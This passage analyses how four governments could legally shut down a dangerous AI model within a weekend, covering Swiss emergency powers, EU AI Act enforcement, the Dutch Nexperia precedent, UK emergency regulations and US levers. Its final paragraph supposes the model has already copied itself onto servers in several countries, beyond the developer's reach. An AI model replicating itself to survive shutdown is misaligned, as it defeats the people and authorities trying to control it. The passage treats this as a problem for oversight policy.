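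In Switzerland, the seven councillors could meet by telephone on Saturday. If they could not, the law lets the federal president, an office that rotates among them every year, decide alone until the others can approve the decision. The council would then have to tell internet and cloud companies what to block. Swiss providers already block unlicensed foreign gambling sites, so the technical step is familiar, though people could get around the block. The Credit Suisse ruling would make the council's lawyers careful about whether the threat was serious and imminent enough.

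The Dutch government would first contact the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Under EU law, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it, but a fine would not stop the model by Monday.

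Dutch ministers could also try a national emergency law. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister in a caretaker cabinet used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to take power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. The minister suspended the order in November, after China had blocked exports of Nexperia's chips and carmakers had run short of parts. The case shows that a Dutch minister can act alone and quickly, but also that foreign retaliation can cause economic damage. A judge might well find that AI models are not "goods" under the act.

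British ministers could make emergency regulations without a vote if the threat to human welfare was serious and existing law was too slow. A prime minister with a large majority would almost certainly get parliament's approval within the seven days the act allows. Deciding to act would be harder, because the government has argued that a purely national shutdown achieves little, and ministers would have to abandon that position over a weekend.

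American authorities have the most power over the developer and the least clear law. The president could call the company and threaten its government contracts, and might succeed within hours. The Commerce Department can require an export licence by writing to a company, as it did with Nvidia in April 2025, but this would not stop the model's use in the United States. California's attorney general could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which judges can grant within a day or two in urgent cases. The company would probably appeal at once. If Congress had passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could give the order itself.

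So all four countries could probably reach some decision by Monday, but only an American order would reach the developer's main servers. Even that order would not stop any copies the model had already made. Hosting companies, police and cybersecurity agencies would have to find them in every country where they were running, and each would need its own legal authority to switch them off.
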